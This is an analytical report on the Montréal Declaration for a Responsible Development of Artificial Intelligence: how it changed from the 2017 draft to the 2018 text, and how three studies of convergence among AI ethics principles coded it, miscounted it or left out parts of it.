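# The Montreal Declaration in studies of convergence among AI ethics principles

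## What is the Montreal Declaration, and what do convergence studies measure?

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018) is a set of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate AI. Université de Montréal launched it on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, Quebec's public research funder, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. The declaration has no legal force. Anyone may sign it, and its drafters hoped that legislators and standards bodies would build on it.

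The Montreal Declaration is one of many principles documents, texts in which an organisation states how AI ought to be developed, used or governed. Researchers soon began comparing these documents to find out whether the organisations behind them agreed. Three comparisons from 2019 and 2020 included the declaration.

### From seven values to ten principles

The university announced the first version on 3 November 2017, at the close of a forum on responsible AI. According to CIRANO, a research centre that helped organise the final launch, the aim was to start a public debate. This draft was based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Each had a one-sentence principle, which the roboticist Alan Winfield reproduced in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018).

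Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had proposed the seven values. The university then put them to the public in 15 workshops over three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, discussed invented scenarios set in 2025 about education, health, smart cities, justice and work. In one, a robot called Vigilo looks after Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, in her own home, and her family can check every interaction at any time. Participants asked whether Soline would want her family to know everything about her, and whether relatives and medical staff would still be responsible for her care. They then had to turn such concerns into recommendations.

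Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, gave larger figures when he testified before Canadian parliamentarians. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he describes an online consultation and more than 20 events over eight months from February 2018, mostly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels. The two accounts probably cover different activities, since the organisers held workshops in the winter and further activities in the autumn. Dilhac said the team had not left the matter to experts because AI concerns everyone, so everyone should have a say in its deployment; because its dilemmas involve values that experts cannot settle on behalf of a diverse society; and because people will not trust AI if nobody has consulted them. He added that companies should stop wanting to write the ethical principles themselves.

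Experts still wrote the Declaration. The credits list eighteen writers, nearly all of them university researchers, including the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau of McGill University, who also directed Facebook's AI lab in Montreal. It is hard to tell from the text how much the workshops shaped the wording.

It matters a good deal which version of the Declaration a researcher has read, because the principles changed between the 2017 draft and the 2018 text. Well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility remained, and justice became equity. Knowledge is no longer a separate principle, and its concern with critical thinking and propaganda moved into two articles under autonomy. Solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development are new. Some of the principles that kept their names also changed in meaning. In the 2017 draft, responsibility meant that the people developing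 AI should work against the risks of their innovations. In the 2018 text, that duty falls under prudence, and responsibility means that humans must not hand their responsibility for decisions over to machines. The 2017 principle of autonomy also included a demand to control the autonomy of computer systems, which the 2018 principle omits.

### Ten principles and 62 articles

Each principle in the 2018 text has a general statement and a list of numbered articles. There are 62 articles in all.

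| Principle | General statement, in short | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-being | AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow | 5 |
| 2. Respect for autonomy | AI must respect people's autonomy and aim to give them more control over their lives and surroundings | 6 |
| 3. Protection of privacy and intimacy | AI, and systems that collect and store data, must not intrude on private life | 8 |
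| 4. Solidarity | AI must be compatible with the bonds among people and between generations | 6 |
| 5. Democratic participation | AI must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control | 10 |
| 6. Equity | AI must help to create a just and equitable society | 7 |
| 7. Diversity inclusion | AI must leave social and cultural diversity intact and must not narrow people's ways of living | 6 |
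| 8. Prudence | Everyone involved in developing AI must try to foresee its harmful effects and take steps to avoid them | 5 |
| 9. Responsibility | AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings for decisions | 5 |
| 10. Sustainable development | AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability, under which artificial capital cannot make up for lost natural resources | 4 |

Hardly anyone would object to the Declaration's general statements, but many of its articles would meet opposition. Article 5.3 requires that the code of algorithms, including private ones, always be accessible to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders for verification and control. A company that treats its code as a trade secret cannot comply. Article 9.3 allows only human beings to make the decision to kill and forbids them to transfer responsibility for it to an AI system, which rules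 out weapons that select and attack people on their own.

Article 9.5 is more favorable to developers. If an AI system causes harm although it has proved reliable and its users have used it as intended, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used it. The glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%. Read literally, the two passages together would excuse the developers of a system that fails almost half the time. The drafters can hardly have meant this, but it shows how much an article's effect can depend on a definition several pages away. Other articles are nearly as vague as the general statements. Under Article 1.3, for example, AI need only allow people to exercise their mental and physical capacities.

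The Montréal Declaration acknowledges that its principles "remain general and abstract" and includes rules for interpreting them. The ten principles are not ranked, although circumstances may give one more weight than another. Readers must interpret them consistently, so that no conflict prevents their application. As a general rule, one principle's scope ends where another's begins. Different interpretations are legitimate if they are coherent.

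Dilhac gave the parliamentarians the example of privacy, which is normally a matter of human dignity but may weigh less in medicine if using the data helps to improve patients' health and each patient consents. The first condition falls under the well-being principle, and the second under autonomy.

The rule about scope also helps with a conflict between two articles. Article 5.10 calls for AI research to remain open and accessible to all and makes no exception. Article 8.2 calls it prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety and is very likely to occur. Under the rule, the call for openness does not apply when both conditions hold. Somebody must still judge how likely the misuse is, and article 8.2 does not cover misuse that is improbable but would be catastrophic.

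### Why researchers began to compare principles

Université de Montréal's declaration was one of many sets of principles issued around the same time. Winfield's list of January 2018 has three sets from before 2017, the oldest being Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and seven from 2017. Those seven include the 23 Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, issued after a conference in January 2017. Sixteen months after his first list, in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), Winfield added more than ten further sets, from issuers as varied as Google, a House of Lords committee and Britain's National Health Service. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched much more widely and found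 84 documents, 88% of which were published after 2016.

It was unclear whether all these issuers wanted the same thing. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled in the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she was hearing of "a new set of AI principles every other day". She could see that some words recurred, but not how similar the documents were, and she wanted a way to measure this. The Montréal Declaration's full report also looks at other guidance. Its second part, as listed on the declaration's website, is an overview of international recommendations for AI ethics.

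Jobin and colleagues asked whether the issuers of AI principles agreed and, if not, whether their differences could be reconciled. Agreement might give governments a basis for harmonising their policies. They also noted critics' suspicion that companies were issuing principles to escape regulation. In an early comparison, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu started from the view that no single set of principles was complete or could cover all the others. They argued for linking the sets in a common framework rather than adopting any one of them.

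### How a convergence study works

In a convergence study, researchers compare many principles documents to find what they have in common. They first choose a corpus, the set of documents to compare. Jobin and colleagues searched four web pages that collect links to AI principles, ran six Google searches and followed up the references in the documents they found. To be included, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related notion in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which excluded any set of principles that existed only in Chinese or Arabic, however influential it was.

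Researchers then code the text by attaching the same label, or code, to passages they judge to express the same idea. They can take the codes from a list drawn up beforehand or, as Jobin and colleagues did, create them as they read. One member of that team coded all the relevant text, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles.

Because 1,180 codes are too many to report individually, two members of the team used the literature on ethics to sort them into thirteen categories, which were then merged into eleven. Having two people do the sorting guards against one person's quirks, but other categories would still be possible. The philosopher Paul Thagard's *Supplement to Bots and Beasts* (2020) sorts the ten Montreal principles under the four values of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and places four of the ten under two values. Privacy,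 for example, goes under both non-maleficence and autonomy. A researcher who assigned each principle to only one value would get a different table from the same text. Four reviews from 2018 to 2020, tabulated in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), covered between 6 and 84 documents and identified between five and eleven principles.

Finally, the researchers count how many documents contain each category. A document counts once, whether it devotes a chapter or a single word to the idea. The declaration's ten articles on democratic participation therefore add no more to a total than one line on a company's website.

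An invented example with three documents illustrates the consequences. Document A requires hospitals to tell patients when AI has helped diagnose them. Document B requires companies to open their code to government inspectors. Document C requires companies to give people the reasons for any automated decision about them, but allows the companies to keep their code secret.

| Code | A | B | C | Documents counted |
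|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI is in use | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| Opening code to inspectors | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| Giving reasons for a decision | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Transparency (any of the above) | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |

The same documents have nothing in common under the three narrow codes but agree completely under the one broad code. Neither count is wrong, and a researcher may have good reason to record that all three issuers want people to know more about AI than they otherwise would. But two documents can share a code while their rules contradict each other. For example, a company that keeps its source code secret and explains its decisions complies with C but breaks B. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) complained more broadly that consensus on high-level principles hides deep disagreement.

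The choice of documents can affect how much agreement a study finds as much as the choice of codes. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports a hand-coding of six texts, among them the European Union's AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The coding produced 75 concepts, 18 of which occurred in all six texts. Jobin and colleagues used only eleven much broader categories and found none that occurred in all 84 of their documents. Narrower codes should make full agreement rarer, but the study that used them found more of it, most likely because six texts from governments and international bodies have more in common than 84 from companies, ministries, expert bodies and campaign groups.

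The declaration has a version of each of the three invented rules. People should know when an AI system has made a decision that affects them (article 5.8), authorities must have access to the system's code (5.3), and people affected by a decision should get a justification in language they understand (5.2). Under the broad code, the declaration would count as a fourth document in favour of transparency, alongside A, B and C, even though article 5.3 forbids the secrecy that C allows.

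## How did Floridi and Cowls fit the declaration and the Asilomar principles into five principles?

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, a doctoral student, compared six documents, including the Montreal Declaration and the Asilomar principles, and grouped their contents under five broad principles. They thought that as such documents multiplied, similar sets of principles would be redundant and differing sets would confuse people. At worst, organisations could choose whichever principles suited them.

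Four of the five principles are the values of medical ethics that Thagard also used: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Floridi and Cowls chose them because they consider medical ethics the branch of applied ethics most like the ethics of digital technology, a comparison that Mittelstadt disputes. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how an AI system works) and accountability (who is responsible for how it works).

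Floridi, Cowls and colleagues had already published the comparison in *AI4People* (2018) as groundwork for 20 policy recommendations. AI4People was a European project on the social impact of AI, and Floridi chaired its scientific committee. The two versions have the same five principles but quote some of the documents differently.

### Six documents and 47 principles

Floridi and Cowls compared only documents that were no more than three years old, dealt with AI's impact on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations that brought together several kinds of stakeholder and had at least national scope. The criterion for organisations left room for judgment. A draft announced by a university in Montreal and a report by a parliamentary committee both met it, but principles that companies had written for themselves did not.

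Besides the declaration and the Asilomar principles, Floridi and Cowls chose a design guide from the engineers' association IEEE, five principles from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and campaign groups. The sixth was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), or EGE, which advises the European Commission. The EGE based its principles on the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights.

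| Document | Principles it contains | Principles counted |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (January 2017) | 23 | 18 |
| Montreal Declaration, 2017 draft | 7 | 7 |
| IEEE design guide, second version (December 2017) | 5 | 5 |
| EGE statement (March 2018) | 9 | 9 |
| House of Lords committee (April 2018) | 5 | 5 |
| Partnership on AI tenets (2018) | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 57 | 47 |

To reach their total of 47 principles, Floridi and Cowls left out Asilomar's five "research issues" because these concern the practicalities of AI development within academia and industry, and five of the Partnership's tenets because these are objectives for the organisation itself. Under one of the omitted Asilomar principles, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, which seems to matter to people outside the laboratories too.

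The total adds up to 47 only if the Montreal Declaration contributed seven principles. The ten in the 2018 text would have brought it to 50. A footnote confirms that Floridi and Cowls used the principles that were public on 1 May 2018, when the drafters were still taking comments.

The 2018 article had to rely on a draft of the declaration because it appeared on 26 November 2018, eight days before the final version was launched. When the 2019 article came out, the final text had been public for more than half a year, yet the footnote still describes the redrafting as under way. Floridi and Cowls did update other parts of the article, such as the table of results, which has extra rows for three recent documents, including the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. They discuss seven principles, but their link to the declaration now leads to a version with ten.

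### What they took from the draft

Floridi and Cowls illustrate each of their five principles with short quotations from the documents. For four of the five, they quote the Montreal draft.

| Principle | What Floridi and Cowls quote from the 2017 draft |
|---|---|
| Beneficence | AI development should "ultimately promote the well-being of all sentient creatures" |
| Non-maleficence | Those developing AI should take responsibility by "working against the risks" of their innovations |
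| Autonomy | AI development should "promote the autonomy of all human beings" |
| Justice | AI development should "promote justice and seek to eliminate all types of discrimination" |
| Explicability | Nothing |

Their results table nevertheless lists all five principles for Montreal. It also lists all five for Asilomar, the EGE and the House of Lords committee, four for the Partnership and three for the IEEE. The total is 27 out of a possible 30, which is the main evidence for what Floridi and Cowls call an "impressive and reassuring" degree of overlap.

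Floridi and Cowls write that all six documents refer to the need to understand AI's decision-making and hold it to account. They quote a word or phrase from each document except Montreal's, such as "transparency" from Asilomar and "intelligibility" from the House of Lords. The privacy principle in the Montreal draft on Robohub would let people see their personal data and "the kinds of information that any algorithm might use". That could help someone find out what went into a decision, though not how the system reached it. Despite its name, the draft's principle of responsibility is about preventing harm, and Floridi and Cowls had already used it under non-maleficence. The mark for explicability is defensible, but it has the weakest support of Montreal's five.

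Explicability was also easier to satisfy than its definition suggests. The 2018 article by Floridi and colleagues quotes "accountability" as the EGE's term for it, while the 2019 article gives "transparency". If either word is enough, readers cannot tell from a mark in the table whether the issuer wanted people to understand an AI system or only wanted someone to answer for it.

The quotation on autonomy also changed. Floridi and Cowls cite Montreal as calling for a balance between human and machine decisions. The 2018 article quotes both halves of the draft's sentence, including the demand to control the autonomy of computer systems. The 2019 article keeps the claim about balance but quotes only the half about human autonomy, which does not mention machines.

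Two of Montreal's seven principles, knowledge and democracy, appear nowhere in Floridi and Cowls's discussion. They do not quote the privacy principle either, but they evidently counted it, since they report that only the IEEE's set, of the six, lacks one. They write that the five principles "capture every one of the 47 principles", but they publish no list showing where each one went. Knowledge would fit under autonomy, where the declaration's drafters later moved its contents. Democracy, which called for informed participation in public life and democratic debate, is harder to place.

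Some of the agreement also depends on how much each principle covers. Floridi and colleagues distinguish three meanings of justice in the documents: correcting past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and preventing new harms to existing social structures. The quotation from Montreal uses the first meaning, Asilomar's "shared prosperity" the second, and the EGE's concern for social insurance the third. An organisation could pursue any one of these and neglect the others. Floridi and Cowls warn that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things, but the table of results cannot show these differences.

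### Sorting the 2018 text

Because Floridi and Cowls read the draft, they published a statement in 2019 that was already out of date. They call the EGE "unique among the documents" in defending solidarity. This was true of the six texts they had read, but the 2018 declaration has a principle of solidarity. Dilhac made the opposite mistake when he said in his testimony on openparliament.ca that solidarity "is not found in other documents", since the EGE had named it nine months before the declaration's launch.

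The EGE and the Montréal Declaration use "solidarity" differently. The EGE wants to protect systems of mutual assistance, such as social insurance and healthcare. Most of the declaration's articles on solidarity are about personal relationships and working together. Article 4.3, for instance, says that AI should not replace people in duties that require good human relationships. Only article 4.6, which calls for a more equitable and mutual distribution of risks, comes close to the EGE's meaning.

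Floridi and Cowls never sorted the 2018 text. The table below is this report's attempt to do so, based on their descriptions of the five principles. Another reader could reasonably sort it differently.

| Principle in the 2018 text | Place among the five | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-being | Beneficence | Easy |
| 2. Respect for autonomy | Autonomy | Easy, except that the article against propaganda is closer to non-maleficence |
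| 3. Protection of privacy and intimacy | Non-maleficence | Follows Floridi and Cowls, but people's control over their data could go under autonomy |
| 4. Solidarity | Justice | Stretched, since most articles concern personal relationships |
| 5. Democratic participation | Explicability | Split, with public deliberation left over |
| 6. Equity | Justice | Easy |
| 7. Diversity inclusion | Justice and autonomy | Split, with the sameness of society left over |
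| 8. Prudence | Non-maleficence | Easy |
| 9. Responsibility | Explicability and autonomy | Split between who is accountable and who makes the decision |
| 10. Sustainable development | Beneficence | Follows their treatment of the EGE, but limits on waste and emissions are closer to non-maleficence |

Prudence and equity are easy to place among the five principles, since prudence is close to the definition of non-maleficence and equity is mostly about discrimination and inequality. Floridi and Cowls put responsibility under non-maleficence, but its meaning changed between the two versions of the declaration and it no longer belongs there.

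About half of the articles on democratic participation belong under explicability, including the requirement that a system's creators be able to understand it (5.1) and the rules on justifying decisions (5.2) and inspecting code (5.3). Article 5.6, by contrast, says that citizens should have the opportunity and skills to deliberate on the objectives of public systems that significantly affect their lives, and on the limits of those systems' use.

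Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide which families get housing support. The system is accurate and unbiased, every family receives a clear explanation, and a named official answers for mistakes and can overrule the system. The city could reasonably claim to have met all five principles. But if it never let residents discuss whether to use such a system, or what the system should aim for, it has not complied with article 5.6. Floridi and Cowls say that justice deals with the unequal distribution of the power to decide, which might cover the article, but their examples of justice are about who receives benefits and who suffers discrimination, and none is about public debate.

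Diversity also fits only partly into the five principles. Inclusive workplaces (7.3) fit under justice, and freedom from filter bubbles (7.4) fits under autonomy. Article 7.1, which forbids AI to make society homogeneous by standardising behaviour and opinions, is harder to place. A music service might treat all its listeners fairly and let each of them turn off its recommendations, and their tastes might still grow more alike. That would make their society less varied without necessarily giving any listener a complaint about autonomy or justice.

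If Floridi and Cowls had used the 2018 text, Montreal's row in the table of results would probably have been the same. They would have had far better evidence for the mark under the fifth principle, because articles 5.1 and 5.2 are about intelligibility and article 9.1 allows only human beings to be held responsible for decisions. But they would have found it harder to maintain that five principles capture everything.

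### The declaration beside the Asilomar principles

The Montreal Declaration and the Asilomar principles have identical rows in the table of results, although different kinds of people produced the two documents in different ways. The Future of Life Institute drew up candidate principles from earlier reports on AI. Attendees at its conference, many of them AI researchers, discussed and revised them, and the institute kept only those that at least 90% of attendees supported. In Montreal, academics wrote the text after a public consultation, and no principle had to pass such a vote.

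Both documents call for AI to benefit people widely, for individuals to have control over their personal data and for humans to remain in charge of decisions. Some of this overlap may come from drafters reading one another's work, since the full report on the Montréal Declaration compares seven sets of ethical guidelines. The two documents agree less on what they would require.

The two documents describe AI's benefits differently. Under Asilomar's principle 15, the economic prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly". Montreal's article 6.3 requires AI to produce benefits for all by reducing social inequalities. If AI doubled everyone's income, the prosperity would be broadly shared but relative inequality would be unchanged. The Montreal Declaration also covers the well-being of all sentient beings, including many animals, while the Asilomar principles refer to people and humanity.

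On privacy, both documents give people control over their data. Asilomar's principle 13 adds that AI must not "unreasonably curtail" people's liberty, but leaves open what a reasonable restriction would be. Montreal's article 3.6 is more specific. It bars companies from requiring people to give up control or ownership of their personal data to access a digital service, so many free online services would have to change how they operate to comply.

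The declaration and the Asilomar principles disagree more sharply over human control. Under Asilomar's principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A bank that decides to let an AI system settle all its mortgage applications has made such a choice. Article 9.2 of the declaration requires a human being to make the final decision whenever it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit. A mortgage surely affects quality of life, so the bank would breach the article. Floridi and Cowls describe autonomy as the power to decide which decisions to delegate, and they allow people to give up control for reasons such as efficacy, provided they can take it back. Their view is much closer to Asilomar than to the final Montreal text.

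The two also differ on explanations. Asilomar's two transparency principles cover systems that have caused harm and systems involved in judicial decisions. If the bank's system turned down an applicant without malfunctioning, the applicant could probably not invoke either principle, but Montreal's article 5.2 would entitle them to a justification.

Asilomar's most distinctive principles are about AI much more capable than the systems of 2017. The full list, reproduced in a California legislative resolution on LegiScan, ends with five principles on longer-term issues. They call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks, and for strict safety and control measures on systems that can recursively improve themselves, with each version helping to build a more capable one. The last principle, titled "Common Good", would permit superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.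 Floridi and Cowls quote the phrase "common good" as Asilomar's expression of beneficence in general.

The declaration does not deal directly with superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. Its principle of prudence covers harmful consequences of every kind, which would include theirs, but the articles under it are about misuse, testing, data protection and the reporting of flaws. Article 5.7 requires that people always be able to verify that a system is doing what its makers programmed it to do. Asilomar's principle 10 goes further by requiring assurance that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values, because a system can follow its programming exactly and still pursue a goal that its makers specified badly. Floridi and Cowls used the 2017 draft of the declaration, which is somewhat closer to Asilomar than the final version because it includes a demand to control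 the autonomy of computer systems.

Asilomar has no principle on solidarity or the environment. The declaration's four environmental articles cover energy use and emissions, electronic waste, damage to ecosystems, and supply chains. Asilomar refers to cultural diversity, and under its principle 17, those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. But it gives citizens no say in how public bodies use AI. The declaration's article 5.5 would open the code of public decision-making algorithms to everyone, except where misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger, and article 5.6 would let citizens debate what those algorithms are for.

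## What did the surveys of 84 and 36 documents record of the declaration, and what did they miss?

Floridi and Cowls compared six documents, while Jobin and colleagues compared 84 and Jessica Fjeld's team at Harvard compared 36. Both larger studies included the Montreal Declaration but recorded different things about it, partly because they used different versions. Fjeld's team used the 2018 text, and Jobin and colleagues almost certainly used the 2017 draft.

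### How Jobin and colleagues found their documents

Jobin and colleagues found 27 of their 84 documents, including the Montreal Declaration, through the four web pages of links, one of which was Winfield's list. The first 30 results of each Google search, for phrases such as "ethical AI" and "AI guidelines", added 13. Results 31 to 200 added another 15, and references added 17 more. The team found the last 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019.

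This method finds documents that are prominent on the web, especially those in English. Of the 84 documents, 21 came from the United States, 13 from the United Kingdom and one, the Montreal Declaration, from Canada. African and South American countries appear only through international organisations.

Some of the 84 documents also come from the same organization or draw on one another, so they do not represent 84 separate opinions. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has three annual reports in the corpus, and IBM, Intel and Microsoft have two documents each. The corpus also includes both *AI4People*, an article in which Floridi and colleagues compared six documents, and the six documents themselves. Jobin and colleagues coded only the article's recommendations, which limits the double counting, but Floridi and colleagues based those recommendations on what they had found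 in the six documents.

### Eleven principles and six citations

Jobin and colleagues grouped their findings under eleven principles and illustrated each with citations. They cited the Montreal Declaration six times, under four of the principles.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What they cite Montreal for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Not cited |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Preventing discrimination; fair access to data |
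| Non-maleficence | 60 | Not cited |
| Responsibility | 60 | Using the term "responsible AI"; attention to what may lead to harm |
| Privacy | 47 | Data protection |
| Beneficence | 41 | Benefits for "all sentient creatures" |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Not cited |
| Trust | 28 | Not cited |
| Sustainability | 14 | Not cited |
| Dignity | 13 | Not cited |
| Solidarity | 6 | Not cited |

The first five principles each occur in more than half of the documents, which Jobin and colleagues describe as an emerging global convergence. Beneficence would have been a sixth, but it missed that cut-off by two documents.

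Montreal may have been coded for a principle even where the passage on that principle does not cite it. The passage on freedom and autonomy cites only 26 of the 34 documents counted in the table, and Montreal may well be one of the other eight, since autonomy was one of the draft's seven values. The passage on solidarity cites all six documents counted, and Montreal is not among them, which is much stronger evidence that it was not coded for solidarity.

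Jobin and colleagues cite the declaration for fair access to data, which they place under justice, beside documents that call for data and its benefits to be more widely available. The citation is odd because the 2017 draft mentions access to data only in its privacy principle, which would let people see their own personal data. That right has little to do with how data is distributed among companies or countries.

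### A draft read after the final text

Two details show that Jobin and colleagues used the draft of the Montreal Declaration. Their supplementary list dates the declaration to 3 November 2017, when the university announced the draft, and they quote the draft's phrase "all sentient creatures", which became "all sentient beings" in the final text. But they consulted the declaration's website on 21 February 2019, eleven weeks after the final version was launched.

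Their method allowed them to include the new text. They were still adding documents that April, and they listed the IEEE's design guide twice, once for its December 2017 version and once for its first full edition of March 2019. They listed the Montreal Declaration only once, with the date of the draft.

Counting the 2018 text instead of the draft would have raised the total for solidarity from six to seven. It would probably have raised sustainability from 14 to 15, because the draft has no environmental principle and Montreal is not among the twelve documents cited in the passage on sustainability. Neither change would have affected the ranking. But Jobin and colleagues wrote that sustainability, dignity and solidarity might be "flying under the radar" of mainstream AI ethics. The final declaration gives two of its ten principles to solidarity and sustainable development, so it was a prominent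 exception they could have discussed.

To count the declaration under solidarity, the survey of 84 documents would also have needed to change its description of that principle. In the six documents where the survey found it, solidarity mostly concerns jobs: a strong social safety net for workers, or sharing AI's benefits so that society holds together. The declaration's articles on human relationships fit that description badly, and adding one more mark to the table would not have shown the mismatch.

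Jobin and colleagues' use of the draft also affected what they recorded about responsibility. They found that documents disagreed over whether AI could be accountable in the way a person is or whether only humans could ever be responsible, and they cite six documents for the second view. Article 9.1 of the final declaration also takes the second view, but the draft did not contain that article, so they list Montreal instead among documents that focus on the causes of potential harm.

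Democracy was a value in the draft and is a principle in the final text, but it is not one of Jobin and colleagues' eleven categories. They mention it in passing under transparency, justice and autonomy, each time without citing Montreal. Reading the final text instead of the draft would not have changed this, because the democracy principle, the longest in the declaration, would still have been divided among other categories, mainly transparency.

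### Where the 84 documents differ

Jobin and colleagues did not take their totals as proof of agreement, because they found that the documents differed over what each of the eleven principles means, why it is important, which issues and people it applies to, and how to put it into practice.

The documents differ on what transparency, the most common principle, requires, why it matters, where it applies and how to achieve it. Some call for organisations to disclose source code, others a system's limitations or the money invested in AI. Some present transparency as a way to reduce harm, others as a way to help with legal duties or build trust in AI. Some apply it to the use of data and some to automated decisions. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations are the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions come mostly from companies. The total of 73 documents therefore shows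 wide support for disclosure but no agreement on what to disclose.

The discussion of beneficence distinguishes between documents by who they say should benefit, but the table does not. Companies tend to write about benefits for customers, while other issuers want AI to benefit everyone, humanity, society or the planet. The Montreal Declaration is the only document cited for benefits to all sentient creatures. A system that made meat cheaper by worsening the lives of farm animals could help customers and still violate Montreal's principle, but the table counts both kinds of document toward the same total.

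Jobin and colleagues thought these differences would make it hard to decide which principle should prevail in a conflict. In their example, reducing bias may require larger and more diverse datasets, while respecting privacy and autonomy may require giving people more control over whether others use their data.

### Fjeld's 36 documents and 47 codes

For *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) selected 36 prominent documents from different kinds of issuers and different parts of the world, rather than trying to find every document. This purposive sample made it practical to compare the documents side by side, but the percentages describe only these 36 and are not estimates for AI principles in general.

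Fjeld and colleagues coded the documents by hand. They read about twenty before settling on 47 codes, which they grouped into eight themes. They call the codes "principles", which invites confusion with the 47 principles in Floridi and Cowls's study. The numbers match by coincidence. Fjeld and colleagues' 47 are the labels they used for sorting, while Floridi and Cowls's are the statements they counted in their six source documents before sorting them.

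| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Examples of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | Prevention of bias; inclusiveness in design |
| Privacy | 97% | Consent; ability to restrict processing |
| Accountability | 97% | Liability; environmental responsibility |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | Explainability; open-source data and algorithms |
| Safety and security | 81% | Predictability; security by design |
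| Professional responsibility | 78% | Accuracy; consideration of long-term effects |
| Human control of technology | 69% | Human review of automated decisions |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | Access to technology |

Fjeld and colleagues describe the eight themes as a "normative core". The agreement looks much stronger than in the larger study. Privacy, for instance, occurs in 97% of their documents but only 56% of Jobin and colleagues'. The choice of documents is probably part of the reason, since a prominent declaration is likely to cover more subjects than a company's short list or a report on a single industry. The themes are also broad, so a document can count towards privacy if it includes a consent requirement, a proposal for new data protection laws or a right to have data erased.

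### What happened to individual articles

Fjeld and colleagues used the 2018 text and discuss their codes in some detail, so readers can trace several of the declaration's articles to the survey's categories.

Article 3.3 gives people a right to digital disconnection in their private lives. Under it, AI systems should explicitly offer the option to disconnect at regular intervals and should not encourage people to stay connected. Fjeld and colleagues discuss this under "ability to restrict processing", a code for people's power to limit how others use their data. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Ability to Restrict Processing* also puts the article in this category, alongside the right to restrict processing in Article 18 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

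The code for restricting data processing is a poor fit for the right to disconnect. If a social media app asks a woman whether she would like a break and she turns it off for the weekend, she has used her right to disconnect, but the company can still analyse the data it has already collected. If she instead forbade the company to analyse her data and the app kept sending her notifications all weekend, she would have restricted processing without being able to disconnect in peace. The broader theme of privacy is reasonable, since the declaration also places the article there, but the narrower code treats a rule about people's time and attention as one about data.

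Less was lost from the declaration's articles on well-being. They call for AI to help people improve their living conditions, health and working conditions, and they oppose uses that add to stress, anxiety or a feeling of being harassed by one's digital surroundings. Fjeld and colleagues call the list "somewhat idiosyncratic", so their readers at least learn that it differs from the others. The percentage for the promotion of human values doesn't show this difference, because a document that promises only to benefit humanity counts equally.

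Article 9.5 excuses the developers and users of a reliable system from blame if it causes harm in its intended use. Fjeld and colleagues discuss it under liability, a code mainly for the idea that those at fault for harm should be held responsible. The code fits the article's subject, but a reader who saw only the code would expect the article to assign blame rather than limit it. Legal liability also does not always depend on blame, since the law sometimes makes a manufacturer pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

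The Asilomar principles and the declaration are both coded for human control, although Asilomar lets people choose which decisions to delegate and Montreal reserves the most important ones for humans. Both are also coded for considering long-term effects, but Asilomar addresses catastrophic risks, while Montreal addresses harmful effects of any kind. A hospital software company could satisfy Montreal on this point by carefully testing its product for years of use, without considering superintelligence.

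### Why the environment nearly disappeared

The declaration's tenth principle, on sustainable development, has no equivalent among Fjeld and colleagues' eight themes. They considered making sustainability a theme but judged that the documents as a whole gave it too little attention, so they made environmental responsibility a code under accountability.

Counting environmental demands under accountability is defensible, since most of the 36 documents contain little about the environment. But the percentages for the themes therefore don't show how many documents address it. A document that calls for lower emissions from data centres and one that calls only for an appeals process both count towards the 97% for accountability.

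The discussion of the codes does not make up for this. Fjeld and colleagues illustrate the environmental responsibility code with other documents and do not cite Montreal. They name only two documents that count the environment among AI's benefits to society, and do not mention Montreal there either. These passages only give examples, so they do not show whether the team applied the environmental code to the declaration. Still, Montreal was the obvious example, because it has a whole principle on the environment.

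Fjeld told the Berkman Klein Center that she had also wondered "what were the big outliers?" A list of common themes is badly suited to answering this, because a subject that few documents treat at length will not become a theme.

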